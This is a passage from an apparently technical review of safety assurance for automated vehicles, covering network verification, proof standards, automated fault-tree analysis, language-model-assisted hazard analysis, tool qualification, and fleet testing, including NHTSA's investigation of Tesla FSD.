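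They conclude that this kind of robustness supports no useful claim about the safety of an autonomous vehicle. When they wrote, in 2019, the methods they reviewed could handle networks with hundreds of neurons at most. Tools have improved greatly since then, but a faster tool does not answer their objection, which is about the property being verified. Still, their conclusion is probably too strong. If a tool finds that a detector loses a pedestrian when pixel values shift by one, that is useful to the developer because real cameras produce noise.

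Some properties are closer to what happens on a road. A tool can check every rotation of an image by up to 5 degrees. It can also check a network together with a generator, a second network that produces its input images. One competition benchmark uses a generator that draws a camera image of a vehicle ahead from five numbers: the vehicle's distance and four values that control the surroundings. The tool then checks whether the distance that the network under examination estimates from the image stays close to the distance given to the generator. This property concerns the distance to a vehicle ahead, so it is much closer to a safety requirement than a property of pixels is. But the images are at most 64 by 64 pixels, and the proof covers only scenes that the generator can draw, so it does not apply to a vehicle in low sun if the generator never draws one.

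Khlaaf and Ryan expect more from verification of planning components, which choose the car's movements, because their inputs have meanings that engineers can put into formulas. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, can already analyse a network together with the system it controls, such as a car that must keep a safe distance for a set time.

### Errors in the code around the network

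The TIGARS note also examines the ordinary software that a network depends on. Khlaaf and Ryan analysed the source code of YOLO, an object detector that the project had used in an early version of its golf cart. They used Polyspace Bug Finder, a commercial tool for static analysis, which examines code without running it. They included the training code because an error there can affect the trained network.

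Polyspace flagged many places where the program released memory without checking that it was safe. The network might therefore load wrong but plausible-looking weights, in which case the detector would start normally and then perform badly for no apparent reason. Polyspace also found memory leaks, which can crash a program after a long run, and possible divisions by zero in the training code.

Another potential error was in a demonstration program for live video, where one part of the software could change an image while another part was still using it. If a car used similar code, the detector might miss an object or report one that was not there. Tests could easily miss this error because it would depend on which part of the program ran first.

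These were warnings, and the researchers had not yet traced which of them could affect a detection. Bug Finder also looks for errors without proving that none remain, so finding none would be weaker evidence than a proof. The case study still shows that existing methods work on this part of the system. Most of the faults it describes are unrelated to machine learning, and engineers could correct them without changing what the detector does.

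Python, which many machine learning frameworks use, is harder to analyse because a variable can hold a number at one moment and text at the next, so tools struggle to work out in advance what a program will do. When the note was written, hardly any static analysis or proof methods existed for the language. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that organisations consider rewriting safety-critical software in a language that tools can verify.

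### Proofs about driving rules

The rules for following another vehicle are easier to express mathematically than the vehicle's appearance. In 2017 Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance technology, proposed a set of such rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They are meant to ensure that a car never causes a collision, although another driver might still run into it.

One rule sets the smallest safe gap to the vehicle ahead:

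d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2c

The car behind is travelling at speed v and the car in front at speed w. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b or harder. The car in front brakes at no more than c. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero. As long as these assumptions hold, a car that starts with at least this gap and brakes as the rule requires cannot hit the one in front.

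If both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds and a = 2, b = 5 and c = 8 metres per second squared, the safe gap is about 29 metres. If the company assumes that the car in front brakes at no more than 6 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks to 21 metres. If c stays at 8 but the company's own car can brake at only 4, the gap has to be 40 metres. The mathematics is correct in every case, but a car that keeps a gap of 21 metres may hit a car in front that brakes at 8.

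IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, sets out the minimum set of assumptions about other road users that a safety model must consider, such as how hard the vehicle ahead might brake. It does not fix the values of those assumptions or require developers to use Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Two companies could therefore follow the standard while their vehicles keep quite different distances from other traffic. If a rule required both companies to publish their values, with supporting measurements from real traffic, an assessor could compare them.

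The formula also takes the other vehicle's distance and speed as given, but these come from the car's sensors and trained models. If the detector misses the vehicle ahead, the software has no values to put into the formula, and even a correct proof of the driving rule does not help.

### How existing standards treat proof

In the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, the table of methods for verifying software units makes no recommendation for or against formal verification at ASIL A and B. At ASIL C and D, it rates formal verification as "recommended" rather than "highly recommended". The table does not specify what to prove, so a proof that one counter never overflows could satisfy the recommendation just as well as a proof of the whole braking function.

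Aviation guidance is much more detailed. DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets a developer replace some reviews and tests with proofs under certain conditions. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, and the developer must justify that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports that a property holds when it might not. The developer must also describe and justify every assumption behind the analysis. If the proof concerns the source code, the developer needs evidence that the property survives translation into the program that runs on the aircraft. The developer must still run some tests on the real computer.

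As with DO-332, an assessor can cite these conditions when objecting to weak evidence. But the American organisation RTCA issued the supplement in 2011 for conventional software, and the supplement does not help in deciding what a neural network should do.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), or ISO/IEC 24029-2, comes closest to filling this gap, though it is not specific to cars. It distinguishes local robustness, which concerns inputs close to one example, from global robustness, which concerns all possible inputs, and it notes that a local guarantee does not extend to other examples. For what it calls a stability criterion, it mainly requires the developer to define at least the set of inputs, the set of outputs and the property expected to hold. The input set must be based on clearly defined attributes, such as the size of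 an object in the image or how much of it is visible.

Anyone who uses such a criterion to compare two networks must apply it to the same task and inputs, with the same objective. This prevents a common misleading comparison. For example, if Company A proves robustness for 95 per cent of its images at ε = 1 and Company B for 60 per cent at ε = 8, the figures don't show which detector is better. But ISO/IEC does not set an ε for pedestrians or require a certain share of successful proofs. Like ISO/PAS 8800, the document mainly sets out what developers should record.

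### What a more specific standard would have to fix

A standard for proofs about vehicle software would need to settle at least five matters. The table gives examples for a pedestrian detector, along with the existing document a committee could start from.

| Matter | What a rule might require | Nearest existing document |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The detector's score for "pedestrian" stays above the braking threshold in images where a pedestrian is present | ISO/IEC 24029-2 |
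| Input set | Named changes with limits, such as brightness within 20 per cent, and an account of how the developer chose the images | ISO/IEC 24029-2 |
| Assumptions | A list of everything the proof takes for granted, with evidence for each item | DO-333, IEEE 2846 |
| Soundness of the prover | Evidence that the tool never reports a proof when a counterexample exists | DO-333 |
| Match with the deployed software | The proof concerns the version of the network in the car, running on the car's processor | DO-333 |

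The developer should also have to report counterexamples and timeouts. Suppose a tool is run on 1,000 images, proves the property for 600, finds counterexamples for 100 and runs out of time on 300. A safety case that mentions only "600 formal proofs" leaves out 100 known failures and 300 unresolved cases. A developer could also improve the figures by choosing easy images, so the rule for the input set has to cover how the images are chosen.

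"Verified" means different things for different tools, and a verified result is not always sound. SobolBox, which came twelfth in the 2026 competition, samples inputs and searches for the highest and lowest outputs. It reports that a property holds if the range it has found contains no violation, and its developer calls such results unsound. NNV, which came fifth, includes a method for large networks that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. SoundnessBench, one of the competition's benchmarks, tests the tools' soundness using networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. A standard could require a tool to pass such a test as part of its tool qualification, although passing would not prove that the tool is sound.

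Rounding can undermine both a proof's soundness and its match with the deployed software. Many proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting 100 million from 100 million and then adding 1 gives 1. A network adds up millions of products, and different processors may add them in a different order. PyRAT, the third-place tool, accounts for rounding when it runs on a conventional processor, but this is not guaranteed on graphics processors, which provide much of the speed on large networks.

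The competition organisers had to change their rules because of this. In earlier years, they accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could produce a counterexample to it, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers checked each counterexample with a fixed version of the software that runs the networks and allowed no tolerance on the inputs. A counterexample whose output was off by up to 0.0001 still earned points, but the organisers no longer used it to penalise a tool that had proved the property. Ladner and colleagues concede that the verdict still depends on the details of the calculation for cases right at the limit.

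In a car, the difference between the two versions can be much larger. Engineers often compress a network by storing its weights with fewer digits, and a proof about the original weights does not automatically cover the compressed ones. The back-to-back tests that Radlak and colleagues proposed are useful here but do not amount to a proof. A standard could require the developer either to verify the compressed network or to prove a limit on how far its outputs can differ from the original's. If that limit is 0.02, for instance, a proof that the original's score never exceeds 0.28 also shows that the compressed version's score never exceeds 0.30.

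For conventional code, engineers can avoid part of the problem by verifying the compiled program instead of the source code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof of how a complete program behaves on Linux, covering the instructions that the processor executes. Such a proof does not rely on a correct compiler, the tool that translates source code into those instructions, but it still relies on a correct mathematical description of the processor.

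### Cheaper proofs of ordinary code

The usual objection to requiring proofs has been the effort involved. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. The effort required may be falling quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a joint project with the verification company Theorem. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), a Google project that tests open-source software with huge numbers of random inputs.

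The project turned these existing tests into statements to prove. A test runs the program on many inputs to see whether it crashes, whereas the proof shows that the test program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives that size as 64 megabytes, more than an uncompressed eight-megapixel colour image needs. A program with 18,000 instructions required about 600,000 lines of proof, or more than 30 lines per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of errors that the random tests had missed and prepared corrections for them.

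No one needs to read all those lines to trust the result. As Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction*, a small program called a proof checker examines every step and rejects invalid proofs, so an AI that writes one has to try again. This makes proof writing unusually suitable for AI. An assessor has to judge the contents of an AI-written hazard analysis, but can have a computer check an AI-written proof and then concentrate on the statement it proves.

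Most of the remaining work is in deciding what to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still necessary, but the 123 libraries support their point. "The program never makes a memory error" is a short statement that applies to almost any program, and the tests already contained most of what Claude needed to formalise it. Proving it does not show that a library gives correct results. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows its published specification, but somebody had written that specification long before.

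For carmakers, these results strengthen the case for requiring proofs about conventional code. Claude's proofs rule out the kind of memory errors that Polyspace flagged in YOLO, and a committee could now reasonably consider asking for such proofs for the software that loads a detector's weights or resizes its images. It would first want evidence from automotive software. The proofs cover single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, but detectors usually run on graphics processors that perform many operations at once. The proofs also would not have caught the timing error in the demonstration program.

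Perception benefits much less. A carmaker could prove that its detector's code never makes a memory error and still not know how often the detector misses pedestrians in dark clothing. AI can help build better tools for verifying networks, as vibecheck's second place suggests, but proofs about large networks are slow mainly because there are so many cases to calculate, and having an AI write the proof does not reduce that number. Also, no one has formally specified which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so neither an AI nor a human can prove that a detector recognizes pedestrians correctly.

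## Automated dependability analysis and the tools that perform it

No proof can show that a detector recognises every pedestrian, so engineers have to assume that it will sometimes fail and work out what the car does when that happens. This is part of dependability analysis. Conventional programs have long helped by calculating how failures spread through a system, and language models now also draft the parts that need judgement, such as the list of hazards.

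### Fault trees and failure tables

A fault tree starts from one unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works down to its causes. Suppose a car brakes if either its camera or its radar detects a pedestrian. The top event "the car does not brake for a pedestrian" occurs if the brakes fail, or if the camera and the radar both miss the person. The tree therefore has an OR gate at the top and an AND gate below it. The basic events, which the analyst does not break down further, are at the bottom.

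A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) defines a cut set as minimal if no smaller set within it is also a cut set. Here the minimal cut sets are {brake failure} and {camera miss, radar miss}. The set {brake failure, camera miss} is not minimal, because brake failure alone causes the top event. Minimal cut sets with one event are single points of failure, so engineers usually look at them first.

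In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer lists the ways each component can fail and records what each failure does to the car. If the camera misses an object, for example, the entry might be "the radar still triggers braking". A traditional FMEA considers one failure at a time, so the engineer can rate a camera miss and a radar miss as tolerable individually without seeing what happens when both occur together.

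### From a system model to minimal cut sets

Drawing a fault tree by hand is slow for a system with hundreds of components, and the tree goes out of date when the design changes. HiP-HOPS, a tool that originated at the University of Hull, generates the tree from a model of the system. *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (2020) divides the HiP-HOPS process into modelling, synthesis and analysis.

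In the modelling phase, the engineer enters the components and their connections, and notes how each component can fail and how it responds to bad inputs. The table shows simplified notes for the braking example, in which the camera and radar share a power supply.

| Component | Its output is missing if |
|---|---|
| Power supply | the supply fails (P) |
| Camera | the camera misses the pedestrian (C) or has no power |
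| Radar | the radar misses the pedestrian (R) or has no power |
| Brake controller | neither sensor reports a pedestrian |
| Brakes | the brakes fail (B) or receive no command |

In the synthesis phase, the tool starts at the brakes and works back towards the power supply, replacing each missing input with its causes. The result is B or ((C or P) and (R or P)). Multiplying this out gives five combinations: B alone, P alone, C with R, C with P, and P with R. The tool deletes the last two because P is enough by itself, which leaves the minimal cut sets {B}, {P} and {C, R}.

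The shared power supply defeats the redundancy of the two sensors, although each note in the table concerns only one component. The tool can also use the cut sets to fill in an FMEA, which shows that a power failure alone stops the car from braking, while a camera miss does so only if the radar also misses.

Other tools start from different models. AltaRica is a modelling language in which the engineer describes how events change the system's state, whereas HiP-HOPS uses connections between components with failure notes attached (*Fault Trees from Data*, 2019). Model checkers, which search a system's possible behaviours, can also find cut sets. Traditionally, an engineer had to alter the model after each result to make the checker find a new one. *Automatic Generation of Minimal Cut Sets* (Kromodimoeljo and Lindsay, 2015) removes this manual step and tries its method on the hydraulics of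 the Airbus A320.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Fifty basic events form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three. Some tools therefore look for single events first, then pairs, and so on. According to *Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems* (2017), such a tool can stop early and still give lower and upper bounds on the full result.

These calculations are easy to check. In the 2020 HiP-HOPS study, the results matched those of a reference model in another program, FaultTree+. Such agreement is good evidence that both programs calculate correctly, but it does not show that either model describes the real system.

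### A correct calculation with a missing cause

An example with invented numbers shows how much a missing cause can matter. Suppose an analysis omits the power supply. The camera and the radar each miss a pedestrian with probability 0.001, and the brakes fail with probability 0.0000001. If the three are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. Brake failures add 0.1 per million, so the car fails to brake in about 1.1 encounters per million.

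Now suppose that 5 per cent of each sensor's misses have a cause that affects both. Wet snow might cover both sensors, for example, or the pedestrian might step out from behind a parked van. Shared causes then make both sensors miss in 0.05 × 0.001 of encounters, or 50 per million. Independent misses add 0.9 and brake failures 0.1, for a total of about 51 per million, which is 46 times the first result.

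| Share of sensor misses with a common cause | Failures to brake per million encounters |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 2.1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |
| 10% | 101 |

The tool computes correctly in every row. If the true share is 5 per cent and the engineer enters zero, the error comes from omitting the dependency. A tool can find a shared power supply because the supply is a component in the model, but a parked van is not part of the car, so it is not in the model. Even a share of 0.1 per cent nearly doubles the result. To justify the first row, a developer would have to study thousands of misses, which would take millions of encounters at one miss per 1,000.

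ISO 26262 already requires an analysis of dependent failures. A more specific rule could require the developer to calculate the result for several shares, as in the table, and to give evidence for the share the safety case relies on.

### Unsafe commands without a broken part

A trained detector can miss a pedestrian even when every component works as designed, and a fault tree built from component failures may omit this case. Analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to look for unsafe interactions instead. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) describes its four steps: the analyst defines the purpose of the analysis, models which parts of the system control which others, identifies unsafe control actions, and works out how they could occur.

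An unsafe control action is a command that is dangerous in a particular context. For a braking command, the analyst considers what happens if the car does not brake when a pedestrian is ahead, brakes when nobody is there, brakes too late, or releases the brakes too soon. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) calculates that a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios leading to losses. Writing all of these out takes a lot of work, which is one reason engineers have turned to language models.

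### How language models compare with experts

*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to apply STPA to automatic emergency braking and to an electricity management system, and compared the unsafe control actions ChatGPT identified with those in published expert analyses. Given one short instruction, ChatGPT missed some of the experts' findings but added new ones. When the researchers took it through the method step by step, it produced everything on the experts' lists and more. The best results came when experts studied each answer before asking the next question, but this also took the most time and skill.

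In the electricity system, a prompt written for STPA raised the proportion of correct answers by about 6 percentage points compared with a general prompt, but it yielded an average of 1.5 fewer correct unsafe control actions per command. A company that judged its tool only by the proportion of correct answers would therefore choose the prompt that yields fewer correct unsafe control actions.

Comparisons with published analyses may also overstate a model's ability, since it may have learned from similar material. In *Engineering Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024) asked a GPT model to analyse emergency braking and a newer function that steers around obstacles, without describing either function to it. The hazards it identified for emergency braking were sensible, but those for the newer function led to incorrect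 results. The researchers, several of them from Volvo Cars, concluded that tests against well-known public examples may not be valid.

Their objection weakens Qi's result and also applies to *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (Abbaspour, Arab and Mousavi, 2024). In that study, two groups of safety engineers analysed emergency braking, one manually and one with AI assistance. Abbaspour and colleagues report that AI reduced the time needed and widened the range of risks covered. Nouri and colleagues did get a complete analysis of the steering function in less than a day, not counting expert review, after they had described the function and split the work into smaller tasks.

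In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 3,000 hazard analyses from industrial projects instead of public examples. All concern the same malfunction, in which a car produces unrequested drive force. The researchers gave nine language models descriptions of driving situations, with three solved examples each time, and asked them to identify the hazard and give its ratings under ISO 26262.

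The best model had a macro-F1 score of 0.261 for the ASIL, where 1 would be perfect. Macro-F1 gives rare ASILs as much weight as common ones. The most accurate combination of model and prompt got only 53 per cent of the ASILs right. For comparison, two engineers who independently reviewed the data agreed on about 90 per cent of the entries.

The most dangerous error is to decide that a hazard needs no ASIL when experts rated it A, B or C. The nine models made this error for 15 per cent of such hazards overall, and for 41 per cent when asked to write out their reasoning first. For hazards rated ASIL C, the highest level in the data, the figures were 11 and 39 per cent.

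Controllability caused much of the difficulty. In one case, a pedestrian was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was travelling at 40 km/h and already slowing down. The experts judged this easy to control (C1), which gave ASIL B, but a model rated it C3, which gave ASIL D. That error would add expense without reducing safety. A few fixed rules, such as assuming the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, predicted controllability better than 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

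Wu and colleagues conclude that language models are better suited to exploring hazards than to rating them, but this somewhat overstates the models' ability to explore hazards. The models scored close to 1 for listing who was at risk, but at most 0.20 for matching the experts' account of the hazardous event and how it came about. They often left out details that affect whether the driver can react in time, such as a downhill road or the distance to the vehicle ahead. The models tested included GPT-5.5, and newer ones may do better.

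Language models can also make mistakes in fault trees. *Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction* (2024) describes a tree that Microsoft Copilot produced for a system that needs two of its three components to work. The system fails if A and B, A and C, or B and C fail, but Copilot left out the combination of B and C. If each component fails independently with probability 0.01, the tree gives a failure probability of about 2 in 10,000 instead of 3. A conventional program could catch this mistake by trying all eight combinations of working and failed components. This kind of check doesn't work for a hazard list, because nobody has a complete list to compare it with.

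### Tool confidence levels in ISO 26262

Part 8 of ISO 26262 requires developers to establish how much confidence they need in a software tool. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* explains the two ratings that determine this tool confidence level (TCL). Tool impact is TI1 if the developer can argue that a tool malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related product nor leave one undetected, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 if the developer has high confidence that its process will prevent or detect such an error, TD2 if confidence is medium, and TD3 otherwise.

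| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At TCL2 or TCL3, the developer has to show that the tool can be trusted, for instance by testing it or examining how its supplier developed it. The ASIL affects which methods the standard recommends.

A fault tree program is usually TI2, because losing one cut set could hide a single point of failure. If engineers repeat the calculation in a second program, they have a good argument for TD1. A presentation from LLVM (2025), an open-source compiler project, lists what the developer should record about a tool, including its version, configuration, known problems and the highest ASIL it may be used for. Bagnara, in *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Devel*, emphasises that qualification applies only to the way a company uses the tool. The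 company keeps the final responsibility, even if the vendor advertises the tool as certified.

A language model that drafts a hazard list is TI2, because if it omits a hazard and nobody notices, the car will have no safety goal for that hazard and probably no test for it. The confidence level then depends entirely on how reliably reviewers catch the model's errors. A company could argue that experienced engineers check every draft, claim TD1 and reach TCL1, which requires no qualification. An assessor who doubts the reviewers would assign TD3 and get TCL3.

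The standard does not define "high" or "medium" confidence with numbers, so the assessor has little to cite. Rating wrong entries and missing hazards separately would help. Reviewers have a fair chance of noticing a wrong entry because it is in front of them, but to notice a missing hazard they have to think of it themselves. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) adds that a plausible but incomplete list does not count as a malfunction under current definitions.

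### Aviation's DO-330

ISO/PAS 8800 gives no specific guidelines for tools that use AI. In aviation, DO-330 defines five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A tool's level depends on what the tool does and on the level of the software. Software levels range from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where its effects would be minor. The table is based on summaries by two suppliers of test tools, one by Rapita Systems and the other LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*.

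| What the tool does | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the aircraft software and could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Could miss an error, and its results justify dropping other checks or development work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Could miss an error, but replaces only the check it automates | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

In aviation too, a developer does not have to qualify a tool if people verify its output. The main difference is that in aviation, the need for qualification also depends on which other work the developer drops because of the tool. According to the text LDRA quotes, qualification is meant to provide at least as much confidence as the processes the tool replaces.

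Car manufacturers could apply this distinction to language models. A model that adds ideas after a hazard workshop does not replace any existing step. If a manufacturer uses the model's draft instead of holding a workshop, the manufacturer should have to show that the model finds hazards at least as reliably as a workshop does, by testing it on vehicle functions about which little has been published.

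DO-330 does not cover this case as it stands, because the criteria in the table concern software development, and hazard analysis for aircraft follows separate guidance. But the document was designed to be independent of any one industry. AdaCore, another tool supplier, explains that other sectors can adopt it by defining their own qualification criteria.

### Tools whose output varies

Testers normally expect a tool to give the same output for the same input. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out that a language model may not do this even when nobody has changed it, because its output is partly random. The supplier of an online model may also update it. A test from January may then be weak evidence about the model that drafts a hazard list in June.

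A company can limit both problems by running a fixed version of the model with fixed settings. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to AI tools for hazard analysis and identified hazards such as unlogged requests and a model version that changes between runs. Their own tool records the version, the settings and a digital fingerprint of every prompt and answer. One of their early results disappeared when they repeated the experiment with fixed settings.

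*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) emphasises that repeatability does not make an analysis correct. A fixed model may miss the same hazard every time. Variation does not disqualify an analysis either. Siddique observes that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees for the same system, and ISO 26262 does not require engineers to be repeatable. Once the company has approved a hazard list, the list stays the same even if the model would answer differently the next day. Rules for conventional tools therefore help control versions, but they do not measure how many of the real hazards a draft contains.

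Conventional software can guarantee some of this coverage. The tool by Tetteh and colleagues creates an empty entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, and the language model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. Nouri and colleagues recommend using fixed rules to combine malfunctions with driving situations, because this task requires completeness rather than creativity. However, this software creates no entries for a controller that the engineer left out of the system model.

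Using a second language model to check the first has limited value because both may miss the same hazards. Tan cites research on more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors.

### Whether human review is enough

Most researchers in this field rely on human review. In *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*, Nouri and Cabrero-Daniel consider it crucial for ensuring that an AI-drafted analysis is correct. Siddique reports that Charalampidou and colleagues had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 produced.

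Siddique nevertheless argues that reviewing an AI's draft can make engineers worse at finding what it lacks. They tend to think in the draft's categories and spend most of their time checking its entries. If they think of a hazard that the draft does not list, they may doubt themselves. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also shorten the schedule. Tan cites evidence that over-reliance on automation affects experts too and that training alone does not prevent it.

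Siddique's numerical model assumes that an engineer working alone finds 85 per cent of the safety issues and the AI finds 65 per cent. If the engineer starts from the AI's list and has 40 per cent less time, the two together find 68 per cent. If the engineer works alone first and then asks the AI what is missing, they find 90 per cent. These figures come from assumed values, not from measurements of safety engineers. The second calculation also leaves out the cut in time, and with the same cut it gives 67 per cent. The advantage of having the engineer start therefore depends on managers not cutting the engineer's time.

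A standard could still sensibly address the order of work. It could require engineers to write their own list before they see the AI's, and to keep both so that an assessor can see what each contributed. ISO and the IEC may deal with some of these questions in the TS 22440 series, the planned successor to TR 5469. BSI, the British standards body, describes the series' scope as including the use of AI to design, develop and verify safety functions. The comment period on the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026. A draft annex to Part 1 is about AI-based tools, but Siddique criticises it for covering only whether people can catch incorrect output, and not how the output affects their thinking.

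A company could also test its reviewers instead of assuming they are reliable. It might secretly remove 20 known hazards from a draft and count how many the reviewers put back. If they restored 12, a claim of TD1 would be hard to defend. Even if they restored all 20, their true detection rate could be as low as 86 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, assuming they find or miss each hazard independently. The test would probably overestimate their detection rate, because hazards somebody has already thought of are likely to be easier to find than those nobody has thought of.

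## Evidence from customers, fleets and the public

Some hazards that neither engineers nor AI tools think of may show up only when many people drive the car. Crowdsourced testing gathers safety evidence from customers, members of the public or their vehicles rather than from trained test staff. The term covers four practices, which produce different evidence and put different people at risk.

| Practice | Evidence it produces | Who bears the risk |
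|---|---|---|
| Customers supervise unfinished driving software | Collisions, near misses and the moments when drivers take over | The customer, any passengers and everyone nearby |
| Cars run new software in shadow mode | Differences between the software's decisions and the driver's | Nobody faces extra danger on the road, but the cars may record passers-by |
| Fleets collect scenarios | Recordings of unusual situations that engineers can turn into tests | People in the recordings lose some privacy |
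| Crowd workers label data | Labels for training and testing | Road users who later meet a car trained or tested on wrong labels |

Fleets collect scenarios selectively because no company could store all its cars' sensor data. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI*, report that Tesla wrote more than 200 triggers to detect signs of a mistake, such as inconsistent predictions of another vehicle's position or speed. The recordings help to retrain the network and become tests for later versions. They can show that a situation exists, but not how common it is. If 40 of 100 recordings show a car cutting in, that may be because the triggers detect cut-ins well.

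Developers often ask several workers to label the same image and accept the majority's answer. If each of three workers independently overlooks a pedestrian 5 per cent of the time, the majority overlooks the pedestrian only 0.7 per cent of the time. But if a man in a dark coat is so hard to see that 60 per cent of workers overlook him, the majority overlooks him 65 per cent of the time. Adding workers therefore removes most careless mistakes but makes errors on the hardest images slightly more likely.

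Labellers also see how the software behaves. Tesla's labellers were employees rather than crowd workers. *The people who trained Tesla's self-driving AI won't ride in it* (The Next Web, 2026) summarises Reuters interviews with nine former labellers, seven of whom said they would not ride in a Tesla that was driving itself. Nine former employees are not a representative sample, and labellers probably see more failures than successes because triggers pick out the failures. Their accounts are a reason to examine the recordings, but cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

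### What shadow mode can show

In shadow mode, driving software runs in a car without controlling it, and the developer compares its decisions with the driver's. Axios' *How to train a self-driving car* describes how Tesla presented the method to investors in April 2019, when it was collecting data from 425,000 customers' cars. The company said it could test many millions of miles a day this way, far more than competitors could with paid safety drivers.

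Comparing the software's decisions with the driver's can reveal a difference, but not which of them was wrong. The driver may have braked late when the software would have braked in time. The comparison also won't reveal a mistake they both make, such as failing to notice a pedestrian at the kerb.

Shadow mode also cannot show what would have happened if the software had been in control. Suppose the software would have moved into the left lane while the driver stayed in the right one. A car approaching from behind in the left lane might have slowed down, or it might have hit the Tesla. The recording can't show which, because the other driver never had to react.

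For the same reason, small errors do not build up. If software let a car drift sideways by 10 centimetres a second, a car 1.9 metres wide that started in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane would cross the line after eight seconds. In shadow mode, the human driver keeps steering back to the middle, so the software only has to deal with a well-placed car.

Shadow mode is therefore good at finding perception errors, such as a wrong estimate of another vehicle's distance, which the car can often check a moment later from closer up. It provides much weaker evidence of how well the software would drive. Ullrich and colleagues note that a developer needs a safety argument before it lets silently tested software control the car, and that Tesla has published no information about its safety argument.

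### Tesla's customer testing

Tesla is the best-known company to let customers supervise driving software while it is still changing. Its Full Self-Driving system (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes on motorways and city streets, using only cameras to see the road. Tesla once labelled it "Beta" and now calls it "Supervised". Tesla classes it as Level 2 on SAE's 0-to-5 scale of driving automation, meaning the driver must watch the road and be ready to intervene at any time. The company keeps changing the software and uses data from customers' driving to develop later versions, though it would say that FSD, as a Level 2 system, is a finished driver-assistance product.

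By February 2026, owners had driven more than 8.2 billion miles with Tesla's FSD, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that Tesla offered 63 million miles of customer driving in five European countries as evidence for approval across the European Union, ahead of a committee vote due on 6 October.

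American regulators have also found problems in the same fleet. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating four crashes in poor visibility. By the end of this stage, in March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concludes that in the crashes it reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

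NHTSA then opened an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles, a required step before it can seek a recall (KSL, *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*). The document opening the analysis, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists six more incidents to examine and extends the concern to Tesla's updated system for detecting poor visibility. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

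This case shows how slow a correction can be, even with a huge fleet. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began to develop the update the next day. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

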